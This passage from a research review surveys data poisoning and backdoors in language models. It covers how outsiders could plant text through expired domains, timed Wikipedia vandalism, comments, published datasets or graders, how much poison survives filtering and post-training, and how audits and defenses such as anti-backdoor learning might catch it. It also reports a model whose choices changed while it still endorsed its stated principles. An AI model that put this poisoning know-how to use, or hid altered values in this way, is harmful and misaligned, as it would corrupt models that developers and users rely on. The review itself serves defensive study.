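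Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a benefit of early exposure with data unrelated to safety. They trained small language models on a collection of music texts exactly once, mixing some of the texts into pretraining and using the rest in a separate later stage. Moving more of the music data into pretraining made the models worse at predicting music text immediately after the later stage, but after further fine-tuning on chemistry, these models retained more of what they had learned about music. Using some of the data in pretraining and some in the later stage gave the best balance.

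In a second experiment, the researchers trained every model on the music data until it stopped improving. The models were then almost equally good at music, whether or not they had seen the data in pretraining. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on chemistry, the models that had seen the music data in pretraining forgot less about music. A test right after post-training can therefore miss an effect of early data that matters when someone later adapts the model.

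Minder and colleagues found a similar pattern for values but not for jailbreak resistance. Training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of all their models, but those trained on reflections early stayed ahead. On one jailbreak test, the attack success rate rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent across the models, and starting early gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 percent.

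### Whether bad data can make a model easier to correct

Removing every example of harmful behavior from the training data could be a mistake if safety depends on a model recognizing such behavior. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using models of about a billion weights. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language, so that these made up from 0 to 25 percent of the training data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

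One method was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Researchers find a direction in this activity that corresponds to toxicity and push the model the other way. That works badly if the direction overlaps with those for unrelated concepts. Li and colleagues measure the overlap as

Eᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, and vⱼ the direction for any other concept. If Eᵢ is 0.8, moving one unit along the toxicity direction also moves the model 0.8 units along some other one. In a tiny artificial model, the overlap for a rare kind of sequence fell as the researchers added more examples of it. In the language models, they found that toxic training data made toxic text easier to identify from internal activity, which fits the same explanation.

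Their main results are toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better:

| Correction | Trained without 4chan | Trained with 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The toxic data made the uncorrected model worse but the corrected ones better. The benefit was small with supervised fine-tuning and large with preference training and steering. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10 percent 4chan data and then declined. A similar moderate best dose could also explain the results of Sam and colleagues. Li and colleagues trained each mixture twice, which is better than most of this research, but the models with more toxic data also trained on more text in total. They varied the amount of toxic data but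 not its timing, so their results don't show whether it helps more at the beginning or the end of training.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the same process may explain why early documents about misbehaving AI led to a better model after post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) offers some support. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini reasoning model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then gave it reasoning training but no safety training. On the original questions, positive documents still led to better choices than negative ones, though the gap was smaller. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the two kinds had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as one trained on neither. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, there was no consistent difference.

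OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient, so the model learns good conduct more efficiently in later training. That would explain why negative documents can help, but not why they did harm when Tice and colleagues added them late. OpenAI added its documents only after pretraining, so its experiment cannot show whether adding them earlier would have been better.

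Filtering early data can still make sense. Under ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues got their best results from models that began with only safe text and later learned from harmful material with explanations, so early filtering did no apparent harm when followed by that material. The effects of filtering also depend on what it removes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that removing text related to biological threats durably limited what a model knew about them, but they note that filtering has not given the same lasting protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A model can avoid giving dangerous instructions because it doesn't know them, but it may need to recognize abuse to avoid producing it.

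The argument also applies poorly to a hidden backdoor, because Li and colleagues knew they wanted to reduce toxicity and had examples of it.

### Fine-tuning data that points the other way

Data from before post-training can also determine what a model learns from its fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models should follow. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described.

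The influence of data about AI conduct can be fragile, as Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. When the methods later gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. This fell to 13 percent when 164 of the fine-tuning examples instead favored the cheapest crew over the charter.

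In conversation, the altered model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the other model, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change. The reverse experiment had a weaker effect, with the share of cheapest-crew choices falling from 92 to 46 percent. Most conditions had only one training run and the task was artificial, but the pattern held across several model sizes and amounts of midtraining data.

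This is consistent with the evidence that contradictory data removes backdoors more effectively than unrelated data. It also suggests that an attacker trying to change a model's general conduct would need far fewer examples in fine-tuning than in midtraining. The 164 examples are not many more than the number used to plant backdoors in fine-tuned models.

### From open insertion to a hidden dose

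The developers in these experiments could add as much data as they liked. Tice and colleagues used 500 million synthetic tokens in the late phases, equivalent to roughly 680,000 documents of average length. That is more than a thousand times as much text as the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. A smaller amount might have been enough, because base models reached their final rates of harmful choices fairly early in midtraining. But the first measurement came after about 84 million synthetic tokens, which is still 200 times the amount used for the backdoor.

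A small dose would also compete with more clean text than a backdoor does, because clean text contains a great deal about AI. Tice and colleagues' deliberately broad filter for such text flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. Among so many documents, a few hundred about treacherous assistants would probably have little effect. For general conduct, the poisoned share of the relevant text may therefore matter more than the number of poisoned documents, though none of these studies tested amounts as small as an outsider could plausibly supply.

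A narrow slant is a more realistic aim. The earlier experiments on product preferences showed that a bias can survive post-training even when poison makes up a small share of pretraining data, and poisoned text about an obscure kettle brand would have little clean text to compete with. If that text behaved like the negative documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment, it would do more harm when added late in training than when spread throughout. But their largest effect on base models came from a phase in which half the text was synthetic, and an outsider could hardly achieve that concentration.

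An attacker may get none of the advantage that comes from adding safety data early. Minder and colleagues designed their fine-tuning conversations to match the reflections in pretraining, and much of the benefit depended on that match. An attacker who can only plant web pages has no control over post-training, which will often train the model against the behavior the attacker wants.

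## Which training phases an outsider can reach

In the experiments on timing and survival, researchers put poison directly into the training data. An outsider's text must first get through a developer's collection and filtering, which also determine which phase of training it enters.

### How a web page becomes training text

Ettinger and colleagues documented these steps in unusual detail for Olmo 3. They took most of the model's pretraining text from Common Crawl, an organization that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the public web. Software extracted the readable text from each page, and simple rules removed spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and non-English text. Three rounds of deduplication then removed exact copies, near-copies and long passages repeated across pages.

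| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Collection from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules and language filter | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection for the final mix | 3.2 billion |

Before the final selection, classifiers sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. The developers trained many small models on different mixtures to decide how much of each topic to include, and favored the best-rated pages within each topic. In one example, they discard the bottom 40 percent and repeat the top 5 percent seven times.

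This process blocks some kinds of poison and amplifies others. Deduplication reduces a thousand identical pages to one, but the model could train on a single highly rated page seven times. The quality classifier was trained on examples of helpful answers and explanations, so it gives fluent text high scores whether or not it is true. Because the data is shuffled, a page's author can't control when the model trains on it, but can still choose where to publish, and developers favor some sources in later phases.

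### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to tamper with large public datasets. The first targets image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images again. When a site's owner lets its domain name expire, a buyer can put different images at the same addresses. At 2023 prices, a buyer could control at least 0.01 percent of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. In a simulated attack on the researchers' own copy of one dataset, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

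The second concerned Wikipedia, which publishes full copies of its articles on a regular schedule. If someone vandalizes an article just before the copying process reaches it, the vandalism stays in that copy even if an editor removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records that an attacker could have altered 6.5 percent of English articles in a given copy. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2 percent. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep the real figure lower.

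Some of these weaknesses are now less severe. Six of the ten image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed, and the most popular download tool can check them. The check also rejects files with harmless changes. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no such hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended copying articles in random order or holding each copy back for a day so that editors could correct it.

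Both methods depend on when a dataset copies a page, which can happen long before a model trains on it. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its Wikipedia text dated from March 2023. That text made up only 0.04 percent of the pretraining tokens. A well-timed edit in early 2023 would have appeared at a random point in a training run about two years later.

### Comments on other people's pages

The rest of the web is a much larger target than Wikipedia, and outsiders can add text to many pages they don't own by posting comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in a training dataset. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

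P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that got through the previous step. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl collection for comment sections. To avoid posting on live sites, they replaced existing comments in the stored pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total. They then processed the pages with the tools used for Olmo 3.

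| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The filters mostly removed pages because of content other than the comments. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for pages with planted comments. Using a language model to repeatedly reword the planted comments in response to the filters' decisions did not significantly improve the pass rate.

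At a rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, many of which have no comment section, to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 successful posts. But fewer than a quarter of the comment pages in the researchers' survey accepted posts without an account, and not every protection against automated posting is visible in stored pages.

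A more basic problem is that planted comments are short. A comment has perhaps 50 tokens and sits among unrelated text, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged about 1,700 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 comments would have the same effect.

Graf and colleagues tested larger amounts, using text that favored one company or product over a competitor. They mixed this text into pretraining data at fixed rates, so the models did not learn it from comments on real pages. At the lowest rate, 0.001 percent of tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights received roughly as much poison as 10,000 comments contain. It preferred the favored name in 63.7 percent of tests, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean data, the figures were 53.6 and 51.3 percent. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of names, so a difference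 that small could be chance. The preference faded more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' command-line backdoor survived better in them.

The researchers also considered whether an attacker could add text to training data through online advertisements, which can appear on thousands of sites. They found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's stored pages. Most of the slots were empty because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. In pages loaded by a browser, most of the filled slots were separate frames, whose contents are not part of the page's own text.

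### What goes into the later phases

Web text dominates pretraining, but the mix changes in later phases. For the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues describe the phases before post-training, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the size of the post-training data. Combining the two gives the following shares:

| Phase | Tokens | Share of total | Main sources | Outsiders who could tamper |
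|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 96.8% | Web pages 79%, academic PDFs 14%, GitHub code 7% | Anyone who publishes web pages, papers or code |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | 1.6% | Synthetic text 58%, web pages 27%, code 10%, PDFs 5% | Dataset publishers, suppliers of the models that write the text, authors on favored sites |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion | 0.8% | Long academic PDFs and midtraining data | Authors of papers, dataset publishers |
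| Post-training | 45 billion | 0.7% | Public collections of prompts, answers mostly from other models | Dataset publishers, chatbot users, suppliers of the models that write answers |

Other recipes divide training differently, so "late data" can mean a small curated collection or trillions of tokens. According to the same source, midtraining accounted for 3.2 trillion tokens, or 28 percent of the total, in SmolLM3, another open model. *Think Twice* (2026), a report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a final annealing mix that made up 5 percent of pretraining.

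The Olmo 3 developers saved small, valuable sources for midtraining because these would have little effect among trillions of pretraining tokens. An outsider's chance of reaching that phase depended heavily on the source. The midtraining mix included about 18 million of the 965 million web documents in the top-rated tenth, so a page already in that group had roughly a 2 percent chance of selection. The mix also drew on a special crawl of scientific and educational sites, many of them taken from hand-compiled lists of valuable websites. The developers kept only the top-rated 3 percent of that crawl but used almost all of what they kept. A tampered page on one of those sites would have been far more likely than an ordinary web page to appear late in training, when models retain individual texts best.

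The pretraining mix also gave extra weight to code and mathematics. On average, it repeated educational code from GitHub about three times and a collection of mathematical web pages more than four times. Some of the code appeared again in midtraining.

### Text that other models write

Much of the synthetic text used in midtraining is derived from text that people published. For Olmo 3, language models turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, made reading exercises from Wikipedia passages, and rewrote mathematical web pages and Python programs. A Reddit user could therefore influence midtraining without writing posts in the format used for training.

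Rewriting removes some kinds of poison but not others. Graf and colleagues planted text in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o mini rephrase each paragraph. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents, but gibberish answers survived in only 1.2 percent. In text meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70 percent of the time and the trigger only 6.7 percent. The trigger was an artificial string, which a model asked to write polished English would tend to drop. A trigger made of ordinary words, like the more effective one in Hu and colleagues' experiments, might survive more often. A slanted claim on a web page is therefore more likely than an artificial trigger to survive into a rewritten midtraining set.

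The model that does the rewriting also has great influence over the result. If it had a backdoor or a bias, it could affect a large share of a later model's midtraining data. Post-training carries the same risk. Most of the answers for Olmo 3's reasoning model came from two models made by other companies, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Olmo 3's developers evidently expected traits of those models to appear in the data, because they removed examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values or that mentioned other AI developers. Filters can catch traits with recognizable wording, but Clarke and colleagues' number lists transmitted a habit of answering in German without containing any German.

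*It's All Training* (2026) presents a single-stage recipe that uses only synthetic data. Under such a recipe, outsiders would have no separate late phase to target and could not get text directly into the training data by publishing it on the web. Its safety would depend heavily on the models that write the data and on the material those models are given.

### Dataset publishers, users and suppliers

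Anyone can publish a dataset for other developers to use, and one dataset can supply several models at different phases. The midtraining set in *EngGPT2* (2026) consisted entirely of three public collections of reasoning examples. The largest, at 46 percent, was the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3's reasoning model. Another 12 percent came directly from OpenThoughts3, which had also supplied many of the mathematics problems in the Olmo 3 data. A tampered OpenThoughts3 example could therefore have reached EngGPT2 both directly and through the Olmo 3 data. Either way, data intended for post-training would have entered an earlier phase.

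*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious programs. An attacker who publishes a dataset has a major advantage over one who publishes web pages, because the examples can already be in the format used for fine-tuning. The examples may also bypass filters designed for web pages, although a careful developer will filter them separately.

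Chatbot users have less influence over training data. Real conversations supplied about 4 percent of the prompts for fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight reasoning model, but other models wrote new answers to them, so a user could plant a phrase in a prompt but could not easily attach a harmful response to it. Users can still skew the mix of subjects. In an intermediate set of about 58,000 chat examples for reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues found 1,284 mentions of a single role-playing character, probably from people who were just playing. They limited each such character to ten examples.

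In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an attacker would need to corrupt the system that scores them. Olmo 3's mathematics problems came with reference answers, and its programming problems came with tests that a correct program must pass. The developers took some tests from published datasets and generated others with a model. Another language model scored open-ended conversation. Someone who altered a reference answer, a test or the judging model could reward bad behavior without adding any example of it.

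Suppliers may have more access than any web author. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that an outside company, DatologyAI, curated all the pretraining data for the Trinity models. The company also generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including about 800 billion tokens of code. Nothing suggests that DatologyAI did anything improper, but one compromised employee or computer there could affect every phase of pretraining. Contractors who write or rate answers have similar access to post-training data, although models did most of that work for Olmo 3.

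A developer's own employees could tamper with any phase and perhaps choose the batch in which poison appears. Cryptographic hashes reduce part of this risk by making later changes to the data detectable. The Metis-1.6 developers, for example, divided their data into 806 files with hashes. But hashes can't detect poison that entered a file before it was hashed.

Public documentation of training data can help both auditors and attackers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the sources used in each of the model's three training phases and how often the model saw them. An auditor can use such a list to trace a suspicious source, and an attacker can use it to learn which sources the developers favor. However, the list describes a finished run, and the developers may choose different sources for the next one.

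### Attempts, demonstrations and confirmed cases

There is much less public evidence of real attacks than evidence that they are possible. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. The only match they found through visible changes belonged to a domain reseller that was showing advertisements.

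Since then, some people have openly tried to poison AI systems. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a campaign that asks website owners to feed faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. An anonymous participant told *The Register* that the campaign's members work for major American AI companies, which would make some of them potential insiders as well as web authors. The campaign has had no confirmed effect on any model.

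According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI had 46,000 followers by August 2026. The article credits such groups with getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on web pages when someone asks a question, so this error does not show that anyone altered a model's training. Removing the false page could correct a search summary, but a claim learned in training would remain in the weights.

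Other widely reported cases are demonstrations. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes how the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. Anyone can download such a model's weights, so her test shows how cheaply someone could prepare a malicious model for others to use, but not that an outsider could get poisoned data through a commercial developer's filters.

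None of these cases confirms that an outsider's text gave a production language model a backdoor. This is only weak reassurance, because a backdoored model can score normally on benchmarks and most commercial developers do not publish their training data.

However, unwanted data has reached a late training phase by accident. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their midtraining sources for questions from the benchmarks they planned to use, they found complete test sets in existing public datasets. They ran midtraining with and without this material, and removing it substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks but left others unchanged. The developers found the material because they knew which questions to search for, whereas they would not know what to search for with an unknown backdoor.

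## Whether to concentrate data audits on particular phases

A developer who does not know what a backdoor looks like still has to decide where to search for one, because there is too much training data for people to read. Olmo 3's midtraining data made up only 1.6 percent of its training tokens, but one person reading 250 words a minute would need about five million hours to finish it. Software has to do most of the inspection, and people can read only random samples and the documents that the software flags.

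An audit can aim to remove enough poisoned data to prevent a backdoor, or to detect that someone has tried to plant one. These aims require very different amounts of inspection.

### An example with 250 planted documents

Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in any phase of training, the number used in the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues. The phase contains 260 million documents, about as many as the largest model in those experiments would have trained on if documents averaged 1,000 tokens. Assume also that the poisoned documents are randomly distributed, the auditor's mistakes on different documents are independent, and the attacker does not tailor the poison to the audit.

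If the auditor inspects a share q of the documents and recognizes a share r of the poison among them, then

documents the attacker must plant = 250 / (1 − q·r)

chance of finding at least one of 250 = 1 − (1 − q·r)²⁵⁰

| Share inspected | Must plant, if r = 99% | Chance of a find, if r = 99% | Must plant, if r = 50% | Chance of a find, if r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 251 | 22% | 251 | 12% |
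| 1% | 253 | 92% | 252 | 71% |
| 10% | 278 | almost 100% | 264 | almost 100% |
| 100% | 25,000 | almost 100% | 500 | almost 100% |

If screening covers the whole phase and removes 99 percent of the poison, an attacker must plant 25,000 documents instead of 250. If equally accurate screening covers only 1 percent of the phase, the attacker needs just 253. But an inspector who reads that 1 percent has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one planted document if they always recognize poison, and a 71 percent chance if they recognize it half the time. Detection can therefore succeed with far less than the nearly complete coverage and accurate recognition that removal requires. Finding one planted document may also help the inspector find the rest, if they share a trigger, an author or a website.

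False alarms are the main difficulty in detecting poison, and they limit what sampling can achieve. One percent of the phase is 2.6 million documents. If the inspector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean documents, the sample produces 2,600 false flags and two or three true ones. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about 87 hours, which is feasible if the person checking can recognize the poison. Screening the whole phase would produce 260,000 false flags, or more than four years of work for one person. A developer who only wants to remove poison can skip the checking and delete every flagged document, losing only 0.1 percent of the data.

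### Late phases, early phases or all of them

Complete inspection suits late phases because their datasets are small and a document tends to have the most effect there. Models retain individual texts best fairly late in training, and a few dozen to a hundred examples can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. Sampling is a poor substitute for full inspection when an attacker needs so few examples. A random 1 percent of a dataset would include at least one of 50 poisoned examples only about 40 percent of the time.

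Fewer outsiders can reach the data used late in training, but an attacker shut out of those phases can still publish poisoned text on the web, where it may be collected for pretraining. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, backdoors planted throughout pretraining survived post-training, so an audit confined to late data would have missed them. Both experiments used far more than 250 poisoned documents.

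The main reason to start audits with pretraining data is that almost anyone can contribute to it. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant text without raising the number of documents they need. Later clean training also makes a backdoor harder to set off by accident.

Poison in pretraining is also the hardest to undo. If Olmo 3's developers discovered poison in their midtraining data, they could return to the last pretraining checkpoint and repeat about 3 percent of the training tokens. Poison scattered through pretraining leaves no clean checkpoint, and Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. Sam and colleagues found benefits from introducing safety data early, but this adds little to the case for focusing audits on pretraining, because their safety data stayed in the mix for the rest of pretraining,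 unlike a few hundred hidden poisoned documents.

However, ordinary curation already makes pretraining laborious to poison. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone posting comments would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the pretraining data. If an auditor removed 99 percent of the poison from a public fine-tuning dataset, someone able to add examples to it would need only 25,000 to get 250 through. The comparison is rough, because a script can post comments, whereas a dataset must first attract developers who want to use it. Graf and colleagues consider 100,000 to a million pages within reach of automated commenting, so curation slows such an attacker but doesn't stop them.

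The argument for auditing all phases evenly is that attackers tend to move to whatever the developer leaves unwatched. This applies best to attackers with a choice of routes, such as an employee or supplier who handles data for several phases. Someone who can only post comments cannot switch to altering the reference answers used in reinforcement learning. Equal coverage also does not give equal protection, since removing poison from 1 percent of the data in every phase would barely hinder attackers. A developer with a limited budget would do better to concentrate audits on the easiest route for poisoning until it is about as hard as the next-easiest.

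Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects them. An attacker who cannot predict which documents an auditor will read cannot avoid a random sample by switching to a different phase. This favors sampling every phase, even if the developer fully inspects only the small ones.

### Poison that looks ordinary

These calculations depend on r, the share of poison that the auditor recognizes, which can be very low. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text, and a language model used as a judge, on data in which about 2 percent of the examples were poisoned. Most configurations found no poison. The poisoned examples read like ordinary answers on the expected subject and contained nothing harmful. If r is 2 percent instead of 100 percent, the chance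 that an auditor finds at least one of 250 planted documents in a 1 percent sample falls from 92 percent to 5 percent.

A language model that checks training data for poison could do better if it knew what to look for. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a defense in which the model reads up to 1,000 random examples, guesses the goal of any poisoning, and then uses that guess to judge each example. In another version, the model receives a full description of the attack, which a real auditor would not have. The paper reports that poisoning can survive data-level defenses. Its test cases include an attack meant to make a model favor Catholicism.

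In some cases no individual example is suspicious. Clarke and colleagues used transcripts in which an assistant games a grading script after the prompt openly asks it to. Some developers train on such examples, hoping the model will link the cheating to the request and behave well without it. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the cheating transcripts alone, 6.7 percent of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned. When four fifths of the training set were instead the original model's own normal answers, the figure was 15.7 percent. In both cases, the rate of misaligned answers stayed low under an ordinary prompt.

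Auditors who check each phase separately might miss such a combination if the cheating examples were in one phase and the contrasting examples in another, though nobody has tested whether the effect survives that separation. Souly and colleagues mention an attack that is also hard to find by inspection, in which a model learns to respond to a prompt that never appears in the training data.

### Filtering in one phase or both

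*Deep Ignorance* offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison of filtering by phase, although its target was knowledge related to biological weapons and not poison. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion tokens of annealing data. A strict filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. A lenient filter passed those documents to a small classifier and deleted only the ones it rated as dangerous. The researchers tried every combination of the two, with these average test scores in percent:

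| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Biothreat-related knowledge | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7 | 56.1 |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9 | 55.5 |
| Strict | Lenient | 30.4 | 57.9 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 30.5 | 57.4 |
| Lenient | Strict | 31.0 | 56.2 |

All four combinations reduced the unwanted knowledge by about the same amount, so it mattered little which phase had the stricter filter. But no model had a filter in only one phase. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an unfiltered annealing phase would undo the benefit of filtering the pretraining data, or whether filtering only the annealing data would have been enough. Training two more models of the same size, one with only the pretraining data filtered and one with only the annealing data filtered, would answer both questions.

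The compute figures are more relevant to how audits should be divided among phases. Creating the lenient filter and running it over both phases took 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model, and creating it took more than twice as much as running it. Once the filter existed, applying it to the pretraining data as well as the annealing data added only about 0.2 percent of training compute. Running it took so little because a keyword list ruled out more than 90 percent of the documents before the classifier was used. There is no keyword list for unknown poison, so a poison classifier might have to process every document. If the documents in this experiment were of similar length, that would have taken about 3 percent of training compute. A developer with enough compute to train a large model therefore has enough to screen every phase automatically. Human attention and classifiers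 that can recognize poison are still scarce.

Filters for subjects can also tolerate mistakes that would make a backdoor filter useless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models and found that deleting individual tokens worked better than deleting whole documents. In their largest models, token filtering slowed learning about medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power. The method could still work with noisy labels if pretraining used enough computing power. A subject is spread over many documents, so the few that a filter misses teach the model little. But 250 missed documents are enough to create a simple backdoor, even if the filter has removed thousands of others.

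The same difference affects how long the protection lasts. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning the missing biology when fine-tuned on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, some 700 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents contained. Filtering a subject out of pretraining data can protect a model through a lot of later training, but a clean pretraining corpus gives no comparable protection against a backdoor planted after pretraining.

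### Defenses that use the timing of learning

Some defenses detect poisoned examples by how the network learns them. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images with nine different attacks and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger that always appears with the same label is easier to learn than the features that distinguish a cat from a dog.

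Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss does not work. The fast decline is an average, so some poisoned images keep a high loss, and several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. After about 20 epochs, many clean images also have a low loss. The researchers therefore exaggerate the difference during early training by replacing the usual loss ℓ on each image with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is 0.5. When an image's loss falls below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images hover around the threshold, while poisoned ones tend to drop through it. The method then sets aside the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss and trains the network to lower its loss on the rest while raising it on that 1 percent. This removed the association between trigger and label even when half of the training images were poisoned, because a small sample of them was enough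 to identify what the network should unlearn. Across ten attacks, accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of a network trained without poison, and the attacks succeeded about as often as chance.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists two later methods that refine the idea. One repeatedly re-sorts the data into clean and poisoned pools, and the other gradually reduces the number of clean examples set aside by mistake.

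The method is less suited to pretraining a language model. It assumes that the share of data it sets aside is much smaller than the share that is poisoned. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million, it would have to isolate far less than one document in a million. If it set aside 1 percent, it would train the model to unlearn 2.6 million documents, nearly all of them clean. Language models also see most pretraining documents only once or a few times, so there is little opportunity to watch the loss on a document fall. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' documents was also random, so the loss on it would stay high even after the model had learned the backdoor, and a search for documents with unusually low loss would miss them.

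In fine-tuning, the speed of learning may even favor the opposite defense. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes stopping training before the model has reliably learned the backdoor. That can help only if the backdoor takes longer to learn than the task, which probably depends on the amount of poisoned data. The image networks saw 5,000 poisoned pictures in every epoch, whereas Souly and colleagues' largest models, with 250 poisoned documents in their training data, were more than halfway through training before the backdoor appeared.

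A defense that relies on learning behavior can also start too soon. In federated learning, the server can test each device's updates and exclude a device whose error stops improving. *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021) found that excluding devices in the first rounds, when even honest devices behave erratically, produced more false alarms and more missed attackers than observing them for a while first. The best waiting time depended on the task, the attack and the defense, so the result gives no general rule for when to begin.

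Waiting is dangerous if the model learns the poison quickly, as does CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) found in *Better Safe than Sorry* that when 0.01 percent of the pairs were poisoned, one pass through the data was enough to make the poisoned pairs inseparable from clean ones. Their defense, SafeCLIP, first trains on images and captions separately for five passes, so that similar images group together and similar captions group together. It then makes one pass over the pairs at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. A poisoned pair, such as a cat with a caption about a plane, still matches badly then. SafeCLIP begins normal training with only the well-matched pairs and adds more of the others as training continues. On three datasets, it cut the success rate of attacks on a chosen image from as much as 93.75 percent to zero, and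 that of backdoor attacks from up to 100 percent to zero.

This test does not carry over directly to language-model pretraining, because plain text has no separate caption to compare it with. Question-answer pairs in fine-tuning data are a closer parallel, but a slanted answer can still match its question and so pass the test.

SafeCLIP's schedule also conflicts with measurements of retention in language models, which suggest that a developer who wants a model to forget doubtful text should use it early and follow it with trusted text. SafeCLIP postpones doubtful pairs, but it does so because a better-trained model can classify them more accurately. Without such a test, postponing untrusted web pages would only move them to a point where the model retains them better. Putting untrusted sources first is easy and could plausibly help, but it needs a direct test on backdoors, since Souly and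 colleagues' results suggest that some backdoors fade very slowly.

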